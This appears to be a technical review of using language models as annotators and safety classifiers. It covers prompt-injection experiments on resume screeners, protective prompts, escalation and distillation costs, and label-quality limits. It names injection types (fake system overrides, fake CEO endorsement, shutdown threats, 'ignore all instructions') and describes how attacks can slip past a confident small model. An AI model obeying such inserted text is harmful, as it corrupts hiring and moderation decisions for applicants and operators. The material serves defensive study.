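Of the three GPT-4.1 models, the largest, gpt-4.1, was the hardest to mislead, but the middle one, gpt-4.1-mini, was easier to mislead than the smallest, nano. The two models that reason before they answer, o3-mini and o4-mini, also differed widely in how easily they were misled, and o3-mini was easier to mislead than gpt-4.1, which does not reason first.

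The labels moved by very different amounts, which the success rates don't show. The next table gives the percentage of criteria labelled 0 when the only protection was putting the resume in a user message. The first row is the average for unaltered resumes, and a lower figure in any other row means that the text worked.

| Inserted text | gpt-4.1-nano | gpt-4.1-mini | gpt-4.1 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
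|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 28 | 29 | 33 | 34 |
| Fake system override | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Fake validation test | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Chosen by the CEO | 7 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 33 |
| Threat to shut the model down | 13 | 1 | 24 | 21 | 33 |
| Single parent | 11 | 0 | 28 | 13 | 34 |
| Past discrimination | 20 | 0 | 29 | 11 | 34 |
| Order to ignore all instructions | 13 | 8 | 27 | 32 | 32 |
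| Guilt | 24 | 6 | 28 | 32 | 34 |
| Illness | 22 | 15 | 29 | 31 | 33 |
| Charity work | 23 | 20 | 28 | 31 | 34 |

Emotional appeals had no effect on gpt-4.1, but both fake official messages worked completely. Every attack worked at least partly on gpt-4.1-mini. No attack removed all of gpt-4.1-nano's 0 labels, and the fake override that worked perfectly on three other models had no effect on it. The CEO's supposed endorsement still removed three quarters of nano's 0 labels, so its resistance looks more like inconsistent instruction-following than recognition of an attack. The correction halves the attack success rate for nano because many of its label shifts were moderate.

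A 0 in a cell means the annotator raised every unmet criterion in all 50 matches. The annotator returns all of a resume's labels together, so one successful text can change the whole set. A downstream classifier would then receive labels that had all shifted together, which adding more features can't offset.

O4-mini's results barely changed even without protection. Akdemir and Levy attribute this to o4-mini being the most advanced reasoning model in the test, but o3-mini is also a reasoning model, so reasoning alone can't explain this. The models may also have been trained differently to rank instructions by source.

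### Separating, marking and warning

The researchers put the job description and resume at the end of the developer's system message, in a separate user message, or in a tool message, which normally contains material that a program has fetched.

They also tried enclosing this material in tags that marked it as untrusted, and adding warnings of different strengths. One warning stated that tool messages are only context and can't override the model's safeguards. Another extended this rule to tagged text. The strongest stated as fact that the candidate was trying to manipulate the evaluation with hidden instructions, and ordered the model not to follow them. In some designs, they put this last warning directly before and after the resume instead of in the system message.

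Each figure below is the number of reported successes in 100 tests, covering all five models, ten texts and both output formats.

| Protection | In the system message | In a user message | In a tool message |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 43 | 44 |
| Tags | – | – | 39 |
| Tags, warning about tool messages | – | – | 32 |
| Tags, warning about tool messages and tagged text | – | – | 22 |
| Tags, claim that the candidate is attacking | 17 | 18 | 17 |
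| The same claim, before and after the resume | 17 | 4 | 12 |

Moving the resume out of the system message gives its text a less authoritative role, and this change alone prevented about a sixth of the injections that had succeeded. Putting tags around the resume made little difference until a warning explained them. Tags show where the untrusted text begins and ends, but a model that has no rule for tagged text may still follow instructions inside them.

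The warnings probably work by stating explicitly that instructions in a resume have no authority, which the model would otherwise have to infer. The strongest warning also tells the model to expect an attack, so it doesn't first have to recognise one. Putting that warning before and after the resume helped considerably in a user message, perhaps because the inserted text was no longer the last instruction the model read before labelling. Doing the same in the system message made no difference, so placing the warning close to the resume isn't enough on its own. The experiment always combined the strongest warning with tags, so their separate effects are unclear.

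The second output format added a yes-or-no field asking whether the resume contained an injection. Across all designs, the field reduced reported injection successes from 182 to 135 of 600. The question may lead the model to treat the inserted text as something to assess, especially if it answers before it writes the labels. When the resume was in an unprotected user message with the fake override, gpt-4.1 gave no 0 labels without the field. With the field, 25 per cent of its labels were 0, close to its normal share.

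The field didn't help every model. It increased successful attacks on gpt-4.1-nano from five texts to nine when the resume was in an unprotected system message. Akdemir and Levy don't report how often the models filled in the field correctly, so the experiment doesn't show whether a developer could use it as a feature in its own right.

The best design combined tags with the strongest warning before and after the resume in a user message. It reduced the attacks' success rate to zero for every model except gpt-4.1-nano, on which the CEO's endorsement and the threat of a shutdown, two of the ten texts, still worked. A cheap model with a good prompt therefore did as well on this measure as o4-mini. The design was chosen as the best of 24 combinations on the same ten texts, so the result looks better than it would on new ones. This is less of a concern because the same design was best for all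 the vulnerable models. Even if the ten texts were a random sample of possible attacks, ten failures out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 26 per cent.

### What a zero success rate can hide

An attack counts as unsuccessful when the fall in 0 labels is not statistically significant. By this test, all ten attack texts failed against gpt-4.1 with the best design and the ordinary output format. Yet all ten lowered its share of 0 labels, by 2.2 points on average, which would be unlikely if the texts had no effect. The test treats the two sets of labels as independent samples, although they concern the same criteria. Comparing the labels criterion by criterion could have detected smaller shifts.

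The choice of threshold matters more for gpt-4.1-nano. With the Bonferroni correction, its success rate under the best design is also zero, but the shutdown threat still reduced its share of 0 labels from 30.5 to 20.0 per cent.

The test also misses shifts towards lower ratings. With the same design, the fake validation test raised gpt-4.1-nano's share of 0 labels from 29.7 to 65.0 per cent, which the experiment counts as a successful defence. The inserted text is an instruction to disregard the resume's contents and then give top ratings. Nano may have followed only the first half, or it may have marked the applicant down for the attempt. Either way, the labels no longer described the applicant's qualifications. Akdemir and Levy point out that an applicant may not know about an injection, because a third-party tool can add one without permission.

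Protective prompts can also change the labels on unaltered resumes. The researchers tried the strongest warning on these resumes and concluded that its only downside was that o4-mini sometimes refused to answer. The counts in their appendix imply that o4-mini left 79 of the 485 criteria on unaltered resumes unlabelled in one run with warnings around a tool message. A live detector would need a rule for handling missing labels.

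The conclusion is also doubtful for gpt-4.1-nano. About 26 per cent of its labels on unaltered resumes were 0 when the resume was in an unprotected user message, compared with about 31 per cent with the best design. For gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini, the difference was about one percentage point. Without human reference labels, nobody can tell which of nano's two rates is more accurate. Adding such a warning to the prompt, like any other prompt change, means the classifier should be refitted.

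Gpt-4.1-nano's labels were also clearly less repeatable than gpt-4.1's. Akdemir and Levy relabelled the unaltered resumes for each comparison, using a fixed seed and setting the temperature, which controls random variation in the output, to zero. In the unprotected user message, the number of 0 labels ranged from 117 to 135 for gpt-4.1-nano and from 136 to 142 for gpt-4.1. This variation is far smaller than the effect of a successful attack.

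### Newer models and other attacks

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, come closest to repeating the experiment with newer models. They hid instructions at the top, middle or end of resumes and tested MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. Without protection, three of the four models frequently followed the instructions. They then added a warning, alone or together with one of three ways of marking the resume: delimiters around it, a special character in place of every space, or an encoding that turns the whole text into a string of letters and digits. The special character marks the words as the applicant's throughout the text, whereas delimiters mark only the beginning and end.

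The effect again depended on the model. A warning alone stopped every observed attack on GPT-OSS-120B. MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro complied far less often when the resume also had the special character between words, but Nemotron-3-Ultra continued to comply. The headline fall in compliance from about 96 per cent to below 6 therefore can't apply to all four models.

In another part of the study, the models marked individual qualifications as present, absent or unclear, which is close to Indeed's task. The correct answers were known because the researchers had removed evidence from the resumes. After they removed three required qualifications, DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected the missing evidence in 87 per cent of cases and MiniMax-M3 in only 26 per cent. Even without an attack, an annotator can credit applicants with skills they haven't shown, and a count of 0 labels alone wouldn't reveal that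 error.

The model's stated reasons could not serve as an independent check on a manipulated decision, because they were faulty too. In all 93 cases where an attack reversed a decision, Roy and colleagues found a new fault in the accompanying assessment or explanation, such as a missing qualification reported as met. They found a new fault in only 8 of the 2,098 cases where the decision stayed the same.

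*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) reports a much stronger result for delimiters. Fencing off the resume stopped every attack, while 16.7 per cent of attacks still worked against filters without a fence. However, the test used a simulated screener that obeys only instructions outside the fence, so the fence succeeds by design. Indeed's results with real models, where tags alone reduced successes only from 44 to 39 in 100, are better evidence. Any annotator could still use one feature of Barach's system, which deletes copies of the fence markers from the applicant's text so that nobody can close the fence early and write outside it.

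None of these protections deals with false evidence. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) examines resumes from working hiring systems and distinguishes hidden instructions from hidden data, such as concealed lists of skills or invented experience. A warning to ignore hidden instructions gives the annotator no reason to reject an invented skill. A student could exploit the same weakness in a jailbreak detector by adding medical vocabulary to an off-topic message.

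*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V3.2 reacted more strongly than GPT-4o-mini to both self-promotion and instructions. GPT-4o-mini largely resisted self-promotion but was more vulnerable to instructions than to self-promotion. The models ranked candidates against each other, so the advantage of inserting text shrank as more candidates did it. A jailbreak detector scores each message separately, so one user's manipulation doesn't reduce the benefit to the next.

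Indeed's attacks were also all in English, and nobody revised them after a failure. The lack of revision is realistic for applicants, who typically copy phrases from the internet and never see their labels. But users of a public chatbot can keep rewording a message. Neither Indeed's experiment nor the study of the four newer models tested attackers who adapt, so their results probably underestimate how often attacks would succeed against such a chatbot.

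### Generic warnings and small models

The wording of a warning can matter more than its position. In *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) compared two defences in agents that use tools. One was written specifically against injection and told the model not to trust outside content. The other, known as a sandwich defence, added general safety constraints. They explored many possible courses of action for each agent and calculated a safety score, which is the share of those courses' total probability that belongs to the ones a judge model considered safe.

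| Model | No defence | Specific instruction | General constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.396 | 0.825 | 0.327 |
| Llama-3.1 (70 billion) | 0.812 | 0.939 | 0.876 |
| Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | 0.423 | 0.925 | 0.909 |
| Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | 0.803 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Without a defence, the larger model in each family was about twice as safe as the smaller one. The specific instruction closed most of the gap and made the smallest Llama about as safe as the undefended 70-billion-parameter version. General constraints worked almost as well for the Qwen models but did not help the smallest Llama.

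Lin and colleagues conclude that generic warnings can be insufficient or even counterproductive for small models. The evidence that they can be counterproductive is weaker, because the comparison covers only seven attacks and the fall from 0.396 to 0.327 is equivalent to half of one case changing from safe to unsafe. The agents also had to carry out actions rather than assign scores. Still, the result agrees with Indeed's finding that the most specific warning protected best.

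The same seven attacks became more effective when the researchers removed the opening order to ignore all previous instructions and left only the malicious request. The smallest Llama's safety score fell from 0.396 to 0.176, and the other three models also became less safe. Models may have learned to refuse when they see that phrase. At Indeed, the plain order to ignore all instructions was also one of the weaker texts, although the most successful one, the CEO's endorsement, opened with a similar order. A team that tests its annotator only with well-known attack phrases may therefore overestimate how well a warning protects it.

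## Cost, and when to call the large model

A team can pay for a large model to score all its traffic, only the messages on which a smaller model is unsure (escalation), or only a training set. In the last case, called distillation, the scores are used to train a small model that handles the live traffic.

### What each arrangement costs

Let N be the number of messages per month, and let c_L and c_S be the prices of one scoring call to the large and the small model. If the large model scores everything, the monthly cost is

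N · c_L

With escalation, the small model scores each message and the downstream classifier turns the scores into a probability. If the probability is far from the blocking threshold, the decision stands. Otherwise the large model scores the message again, and a second classifier, fitted to the large model's scores, decides. If a share e of the messages goes to the large model, the cost is

N · (c_S + e · c_L)

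This arrangement is cheaper than the first as long as e is below 1 − c_S/c_L. Basing escalation on the classifier's probability instead of on each score saves calls to the large model, because an uncertain professionalism score doesn't matter when the other three scores already determine the decision.

With distillation, the large model labels M messages, training the student costs F, and running it costs R per month. The first month costs

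M · c_L + F + R

and each later month costs R.

Suppose a platform receives a million messages a month, and each call uses 750 input tokens and 150 output tokens. Subramanian lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, or $0.006 per message. Claude Haiku 5.5, at $0.10 and $0.50, costs $0.00015. When Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested the decision model Jev in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, it cost $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output, or about $0.00003 per message. For distillation, assume 20,000 labelled messages, $300 for training and a rented server at $400 a month.

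| Arrangement | First month | Later months |
|---|---|---|
| Opus scores everything | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Jev first, 60% escalated to Opus | $3,632 | $3,632 |
| Jev first, 17% escalated to Opus | $1,052 | $1,052 |
| Opus labels 20,000 messages, a student scores the rest | $820 | $400 |
| Haiku scores everything | $150 | $150 |

The cheapest option uses no large model. Haiku was almost as accurate as Opus at judging whether a reply stays on topic, and it mostly resisted injected notes, so a team should test a cheap commercial model before building anything more complicated. Escalation and distillation make sense for features where the cheap model is clearly worse, such as those that require reasoning.

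Whether the student model saves money depends on traffic as well as the price per message. At $0.006 per message, Opus could score all 2,302 messages in the clinical platform's data for about $14. Below roughly 67,000 messages a month, the student's server alone would cost more than sending every message to Opus.

### Measured results of escalation

Subramanian tested escalation to Opus with three decision models as the first stage. The models compared chatbot replies rather than scoring features. For each benchmark, Subramanian used 30 per cent of the prompts to choose the lowest confidence threshold at which the combined system came within a point of Opus, and kept that threshold for the remaining prompts.

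| Benchmark | First stage | First stage alone | Escalated | Combined | Opus alone | Cost relative to Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | pplx-decider | 90.0% | 17% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 21% |
| LLMBar | Jev | 87.5% | 10% | 90.7% | 91.7% | 15% |
| LLMBar | Kev-4B | 78.2% | 80% | 91.0% | 91.7% | 83% |
| JudgeBench | pplx-decider | 81.5% | 41% | 91.5% | 94.4% | 43% |
| JudgeBench | Jev | 81.5% | 60% | 92.3% | 94.4% | 62% |
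| JudgeBench | Kev-4B | 65.3% | 67% | 89.5% | 94.4% | 70% |
| RewardBench 2 | pplx-decider | 81.1% | 6% | 84.7% | 90.5% | 8% |
| RewardBench 2 | Jev | 82.0% | 0% | 82.0% | 90.5% | 2% |
| RewardBench 2 | Kev-4B | 68.5% | 16% | 73.4% | 90.5% | 17% |

On LLMBar, pplx-decider matched Opus at a fifth of the cost, but this is less impressive because the decision model was already within 1.7 points of Opus, or about five of the roughly 290 test pairs. On JudgeBench, where the gap was 13 points, the system had to escalate 41 to 60 per cent of the pairs and still ended two to three points below Opus. Escalating the same shares at random would have given 86.7 and 89.2 per cent, so using the models' confidence to choose which pairs to escalate added three to five points.

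On RewardBench 2, the thresholds did not carry over from the development prompts to the test prompts. Jev escalated nothing and stayed 8.5 points below Opus. For Kev-4B, the 78 development items happened to be easier than the test items, so the threshold was too permissive.

Li, Miao and colleagues used an earlier version of Jev and escalated some pairs to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 1,340 pairs from the original RewardBench, the combined system escalated 25 per cent and cost 27 per cent as much as GPT-6 alone. It was also slightly more accurate, at 93.7 per cent against 92.4, which is possible because the two models make different mistakes. On 270 JudgeBench pairs, it escalated 65 per cent and was 92.2 per cent accurate, against 93.0 for GPT-6. The team then ran the system live on 570 pairs from two new sources, where Jev alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. The combined system matched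 GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2 per cent, but it escalated 74 per cent of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the fee.

Escalation can also shorten the wait for an answer. In a live run on 510 pairs from the first set, the median answer took 0.27 seconds with escalation, compared with 2.10 seconds for GPT-6 alone. On the new sources, the medians were close, at 1.87 seconds with escalation and 1.91 for GPT-6 alone, because most pairs went through both models.

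### Why the small model's confidence has to track its errors

The accuracy of a system with escalation is

A = (1 − e) · a_S + e · a_L

where a_S is the small model's accuracy on the messages it keeps, and a_L is the large model's accuracy on the messages it receives. In a pooled analysis of 4,850 judgments, Li, Miao and colleagues let Jev keep every verdict to which it gave a probability of at least 0.9. Jev kept 77 per cent of the judgments and got 94.7 per cent of them right, about the same as GPT-6 on those items. On the other 23 per cent, GPT-6 was right in 75.0 per cent of cases and Jev in 67.7. The system's accuracy was therefore 0.77 × 94.7 + 0.23 × 75.0, or about 90.2 per cent, against 90.0 for GPT-6 alone. Spending the same money on randomly chosen items gave 89.0 per cent.

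The gain depends on how well the small model's confidence separates its wrong verdicts from its right ones. Subramanian measured this separation as an AUC across five benchmarks, and it ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 for pplx-decider, 0.71 to 0.88 for Jev and 0.63 to 0.81 for Kev-4B. Kev-4B's lower range helps explain why it had to escalate 80 per cent of the LLMBar pairs.

A cheap model saves little money if its confidence is a poor guide to whether its answers are right. When Li, Miao and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini first and used GPT-6 as the fallback, they could justify keeping the smaller model's answers on only 8 per cent of the JudgeBench pairs, and the system cost 98 per cent as much as GPT-6 alone.

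If a small model's probabilities are all too high, a team can raise the threshold to compensate. Poor calibration is a bigger problem when the team applies one threshold to different kinds of text. Jev needed no escalation to stay within half a point of GPT-6 on RewardBench, but it needed a threshold of 0.8 on a test of factual support and 0.99 on JudgeBench. A platform that adds a new type of case may therefore need a new threshold, even if neither model has changed.

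Small samples make the choice risky. For each labelled example, Li, Miao and colleagues record a difference d, which is −1 if only the large model alone was right, +1 if only the combined system was right, and 0 otherwise. Their cautious rule accepts a threshold only if

d̄ − 1.645 · s/√n ≥ −0.02

where d̄ is the average difference, s its standard deviation and n the number of examples. Suppose the system loses two of 100 examples and gains none. The average loss is exactly two points, which a simpler rule would accept, but the bound is −0.02 − 1.645 × 0.14/10 = −0.043, so the cautious rule demands a stricter threshold. With about 100 labels, it reduced the risk of losing more than two points from about 45 to about 5 per cent.

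### When the small model is confidently wrong

If the small model assigns a probability of 0.97 to a wrong verdict, a threshold of 0.9 won't escalate the case, however good the large model is. Misleading style causes such errors. On RM-Bench, Jev was wrong in 1.5 per cent of its confident verdicts when the better answer was more elaborate and 7.9 per cent when the worse answer was more elaborate. A threshold of 0.99 brought accuracy on the second group back to GPT-6's level, but only by escalating 76 per cent of it. On general chatbot replies without reference text, Jev detected unsupported claims at close to chance, with an average confidence of 0.91. Its confidence there had an AUC of 0.498, so no threshold would have helped.

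This weakness matters most for injection, because an attacker may need to mislead only the cheaper model. An attack succeeds if it misleads the small model and leaves it confident, or if the system escalates the message and the attack misleads the large model too. The note to the evaluator reversed 23 per cent of Jev's correct verdicts. If half of these reversals were confident, about 12 per cent of such attacks would succeed without Opus receiving the text. Subramanian measured injection and escalation separately, so the share of confident reversals is unknown.

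To reduce the risk, the team could add a separate check for text that addresses the annotator and escalate any message it flags, regardless of the small model's confidence. The team could also send the large model a random 2 per cent of the messages that the small model kept, to measure how often the two disagree when the small one is sure. This would cost about $100 a month in the example with 17 per cent escalation. The sample would detect a common attack but could easily miss a rare one.

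### FlexGuard: training a small model on severity scores

*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety model with 8 billion parameters, trained by distillation, that returns a harm category and a risk score from 0 to 100. The training texts came from public datasets that label texts only as safe or unsafe, so a large model had to supply the degrees of severity.

The large model received written rubrics that divide the scale into five 20-point levels, from benign to extreme. The researchers compared three candidate models with human annotators on 1,000 texts and chose Doubao-1.6-Pro, which agreed with people on 69.9 per cent of user prompts and 63.2 per cent of chatbot replies. GPT-5 agreed with them on 51.8 per cent of prompts and 52.8 per cent of replies.

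They then used the datasets' original labels to correct the scores. A text labelled safe had to end up between 0 and 40 and an unsafe one between 40 and 100:

r = a + (r′/100) · (b − a)

Here r′ is the large model's score, and a and b are the ends of the permitted range. A raw score of 70 becomes 28 if the dataset's label is safe and 82 if it is unsafe. The correction raised agreement with people by about two points, but it also changes scores that did not conflict with the label. For example, a safe text with a raw score of 30 drops to 12, which moves it from the second level to the first.

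The student, built on Qwen3-8B, first learned to imitate the large model's written reasons and corrected scores. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for the right category and for a score close to the target:

score reward = 2 − 4 · |predicted − target| / E

E is the largest possible error for that target. If the target is 80, a prediction of 80 gets a reward of 2, 60 gets 1 and 0 gets −2. Nearly right answers therefore get partial credit, which they would not if the reward were for a correct safe-or-unsafe verdict.

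An operator adapts the finished model by moving a threshold. A strict policy blocks everything scoring 20 or higher, a moderate one 40 or higher, and a loose one 60 or higher. An operator with a few hundred labelled examples can instead choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 on them. Ding and colleagues tested both methods on 4,000 texts with human severity labels. The table gives F1 for harmful texts. The last row gives the score of a detector that flags everything, calculated from the make-up of the test set.

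| Model | Prompts, strict | Prompts, moderate | Prompts, loose | Replies, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, tuned thresholds | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 | 80.3 |
| FlexGuard, thresholds 20, 40 and 60 | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 | 78.7 |
| Doubao-1.8 | 78.1 | 79.9 | 73.8 | 76.1 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 | 76.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 | 68.9 |
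| Flagging everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 | 53.7 |

FlexGuard did best under all three policies. Scores drop from the strict policy to the loose one partly because the share of harmful texts in the test falls from half to a quarter. Llama Guard 3's score under the strict policy is the same as the score for flagging every text.

Doubao-1.6-Pro, the teacher, was not among the models tested, so the comparison doesn't show that FlexGuard surpassed it. GPT-5 and Doubao-1.8 could give only yes-or-no verdicts, so part of FlexGuard's lead may come from its graded score. The human labels may also favour FlexGuard. People made them by correcting a language model's proposals, and that model may have been Doubao-1.6-Pro, since the reported agreement with people is identical for both. On public benchmarks with safe-or-unsafe labels, FlexGuard averaged 84.0 on prompts, level with Qwen3Guard's loose setting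 and just below BingoGuard's 84.4. It led on replies by less than a point.

The best evidence that the large model's scores help comes from versions of the student trained without some of the steps. A version trained only on safe-or-unsafe labels averaged 64.3 on prompts. Training on the large model's corrected scores raised this to 77.9, and reinforcement learning raised it to 81.8. The student's size also mattered, as a version with 4 billion parameters did noticeably worse.

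### SafetyAnalyst: training small models on many features

FlexGuard distils a single score, whereas *SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) distils a set of features and keeps a separate classifier, which is closer to the clinical detector's design. Five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, listed who could be affected if a chatbot complied with a user's prompt, the harmful and beneficial actions that could follow, and the effects of each action. They also rated the likelihood, extent and immediacy of each effect. Two student models with 8 billion parameters each learned to write these analyses, one for harms and one for benefits.

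A formula with 28 weights turns the lists into a harmfulness score:

H = Σ γ · W_action · W_likelihood · W_extent · W_immediacy

The sum runs over every effect on every person or group, and γ discounts delayed effects and benefits. The researchers fitted the weights to 500 labelled prompts separately for several of the models, and tested each combination on 300 further prompts.

| Source of the features | F1 | ROC-AUC |
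|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.8 | 94.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.7 | 92.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 88.1 | 95.9 |
| Students (8 billion) | 88.8 | 93.4 |

Decisions based on the student models' features were about as good as those based on the large models' features. With 300 prompts, the three-point gap between the students and GPT-4o could be due to chance. On a broader set of public benchmarks, the students and the formula averaged an F1 of 0.81, while existing moderation systems scored below 0.72.

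Distillation saved less than the students' size suggests, because it lowered the price of each token but not the number of tokens. The large models wrote 18.5 million features for 18,901 prompts, or almost 1,000 per prompt, and a student that imitates them has to write lists of similar length for every live message. A student that output four numbers, as the clinical encoders do, would avoid the expense of generating these lists.

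### What the student inherits

Both projects suggest that a student can learn to judge ordinary texts, including degrees of severity, nearly as well as a large model. But a student trained on four scores needs new labels and more training before it can apply a new definition, such as whether an instruction makes clinical sense, while a large model only needs to be asked. An operator can adjust FlexGuard's threshold to make decisions stricter or looser, but this doesn't change what counts as severe. SafetyAnalyst is more flexible because an operator can raise the weight of one type of harm without changing the others, but only for harms that the students already describe.

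A student trained on texts paired with a large model's scores has no obvious way to learn that model's resistance to injection. If none of the texts contains an instruction to the annotator, the scores don't show how the large model would have handled one. A generative student may then be as easy to mislead as Qwen3.5-4B was. The accuracy figures for FlexGuard and SafetyAnalyst don't measure this. Llama Guard 3's students did match it on adversarial prompts, but those were jailbreaks aimed at a chatbot, not instructions aimed at the classifier.

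However, developers can train resistance directly. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues took 13,838 prompts that disguise a plain request with jailbreak techniques and paired each one with the features of its undisguised original. The students thus learned to give both versions the same analysis, and the large models never had to analyze the disguised ones. The same method should work for injection. A developer could take a message that the large model has already scored, insert an instruction to award full marks, and keep the original scores as the target. Training on many different wordings of the instruction could make the student more resistant than its teacher, though only a test with unfamiliar wordings would show whether that resistance generalizes.

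A team can also combine the two arrangements by using the student as the first stage and escalating its uncertain messages to the large model. The team can then add the large model's scores for those messages to the next round of training at no extra cost. These scores cover only the uncertain messages, so the team still needs the random sample to correct the student's confident errors.

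## What a larger annotator cannot repair

Nguyen and colleagues' classifiers misjudged 16 to 22 of the 281 test messages even when they used the human ratings instead of predicted scores. These errors come from the choice of features and from the reference labels. Live use adds more errors because users send messages unlike those in the training data, and because language models tend to make the same mistakes as one another.

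### Features that nobody scores

A polite request for the answer to a clinical case gets good scores on all four of the clinical scales, and it deserves them. Suppose 100 messages deserve top marks on every scale, and four of them are requests of this kind. The classifier has to treat all 100 alike. If it lets them through, it misses four jailbreaks, and if it blocks them, it raises 96 false alarms. For any set of features, the lowest possible number of errors is

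Σ min(J_s, H_s)

where J_s and H_s are the numbers of jailbreaks and harmless messages with the combination of scores s. A better annotator puts more messages in the right combination, but only a new feature can divide a combination that contains both kinds.

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) describes a labelling system with a gap of this sort. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct records ten attributes of a request and a chatbot's reply, such as the topic and whether the reply is a refusal, and eight handwritten rules turn the attributes into a verdict. If someone asks for a method or steps on a sensitive topic, the rules count any reply with useful content that isn't a refusal as harmful. No attribute records whether the content is dangerous or a safe alternative, so a reply that steers the user towards something safe gets the lowest rank.

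The obvious remedy is to add the missing feature. A large generative annotator helps with this because it can start from a written definition, whereas training another clinical encoder would take 13,812 new ratings if six people again rated all 2,302 messages.

The team still needs labelled examples to fit the new feature's weight, and more to check the result. Measuring a detection rate of about 80 per cent to within ten points takes roughly 60 messages of the relevant kind. If one message in 100 is a polite request for the answer, the team would have to sample about 6,000 messages at random to get 60 such requests. At that rate, the whole clinical dataset would contain about 23. The team can write or collect examples instead, but it then has to measure false alarms separately on ordinary traffic.

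New features also cover only the harms that somebody has noticed. Adding the annotator's overall verdict as a feature could catch some of the others, but the design would lose some of its appeal because the operator could not tell why a verdict was high.

### The ceiling set by the reference labels

Suppose a share ε of the reference labels is wrong at random. A detector whose true accuracy is a then has a measured accuracy of

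a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε

If a random tenth of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector scores 90 per cent, and an improvement in true accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent is measured as an improvement from 82 to 86. Random label errors therefore make an improvement look smaller, but on average they don't reverse it.

Systematic label errors can reverse a larger annotator's measured advantage. Raters might, for example, wrongly label ten of 100 messages as jailbreaks because students phrased harmless remarks casually. A small annotator also gives casual language low scores, so its detector repeats all ten mistakes. A larger annotator recognises the remarks as harmless, so its detector can score worse against the raters' labels despite being right about those messages.

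| Detector | Matches the 10 wrong labels | Matches the 90 right labels | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the small annotator | 10 | 82 | 92% | 82% |
| With the larger annotator | 0 | 87 | 87% | 97% |

The larger annotator appears five points worse, although it is actually 15 points better. If the training labels have the same fault, refitting adds to the problem because the classifier learns to penalise casual language.

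Disagreement among raters also limits the measured accuracy of the feature scores. If single ratings of a message have a standard deviation of 0.6, the average of six independent ratings has a standard deviation of 0.6/√6, or 0.24. An annotator that always predicted the average of a very large panel would therefore have an RMSE of 0.24 against the panel of six. The best encoder for professionalism had an RMSE of 0.44. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how much their raters disagreed, so it is unclear how much a better annotator could reduce that error.

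Lyu and Rahmani report agreement among six people who rated 200 prompts on the attributes that describe the request. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, ranged from 0.83 for the topic to 0.30 for whether the user presents the request as study or research. The forms may partly explain the low figure, since two raters had a single field for this attribute and the other four had two.

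The topic ratings show how correct answers can be marked wrong when the reference is incomplete. The language model could choose among ten topics, but the raters' forms offered only four. Of the model's 40 mismatches, 30 were topics missing from the forms, such as violence or deception. The model's measured accuracy was 79 per cent. If all 30 were right, its accuracy would be 95 per cent.

Low agreement among raters doesn't account for every error, though. The raters agreed about equally well on whether a request asks for a method (0.46) and whether it asks for explicit steps (0.45), but the model matched their most common rating in 94 per cent of cases for methods and 76 per cent for steps. All 43 of its errors on steps were requests that it wrongly marked as asking for them. A clearer definition or a better annotator might remove many of these errors.

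A team comparing two annotators only needs to relabel the messages on which the two detectors disagree, because the rest don't affect the comparison. In the invented example, that is between 15 and 21 of the 100 messages. People who don't know which detector gave which verdict can judge these again. A large model can also flag doubtful labels, but if it corrects them itself, the next test will measure how well it agrees with its own labels.

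### Unfamiliar kinds of input

A classifier can misclassify an unfamiliar message even when the annotator scores it correctly. If a medical school started teaching students to make small talk with nervous patients, the annotator would correctly give such remarks low relevance scores, but a classifier fitted to messages from last year's students would count those low scores as evidence of a jailbreak.

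Ordinary tests reveal little about this because the test messages come from the same sources as the training messages. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much these tests miss, using 18 public datasets that together contain about 105,000 prompts, 47 per cent of them malicious. The attacks include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and instructions hidden in emails, code or tool output.

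The detectors are linear probes. A language model processes the prompt, and a logistic regression classifies the prompt from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally. For Llama-3.1-8B, these are 4,096 numbers taken at the end of the user's message. Fomin first tested the probes with ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the probe instead trains on all the datasets but one and classifies the prompts in that one, and each dataset is left out once. Fomin merged two very similar datasets for this test, which left 17.

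| Model that supplied the activations | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | not run | 0.910 |

With Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that a harmless prompt outranks a malicious one rose from 0.4 to 8.8 per cent. This increase did not show up on ordinary test sets, where the AUC was 0.997.

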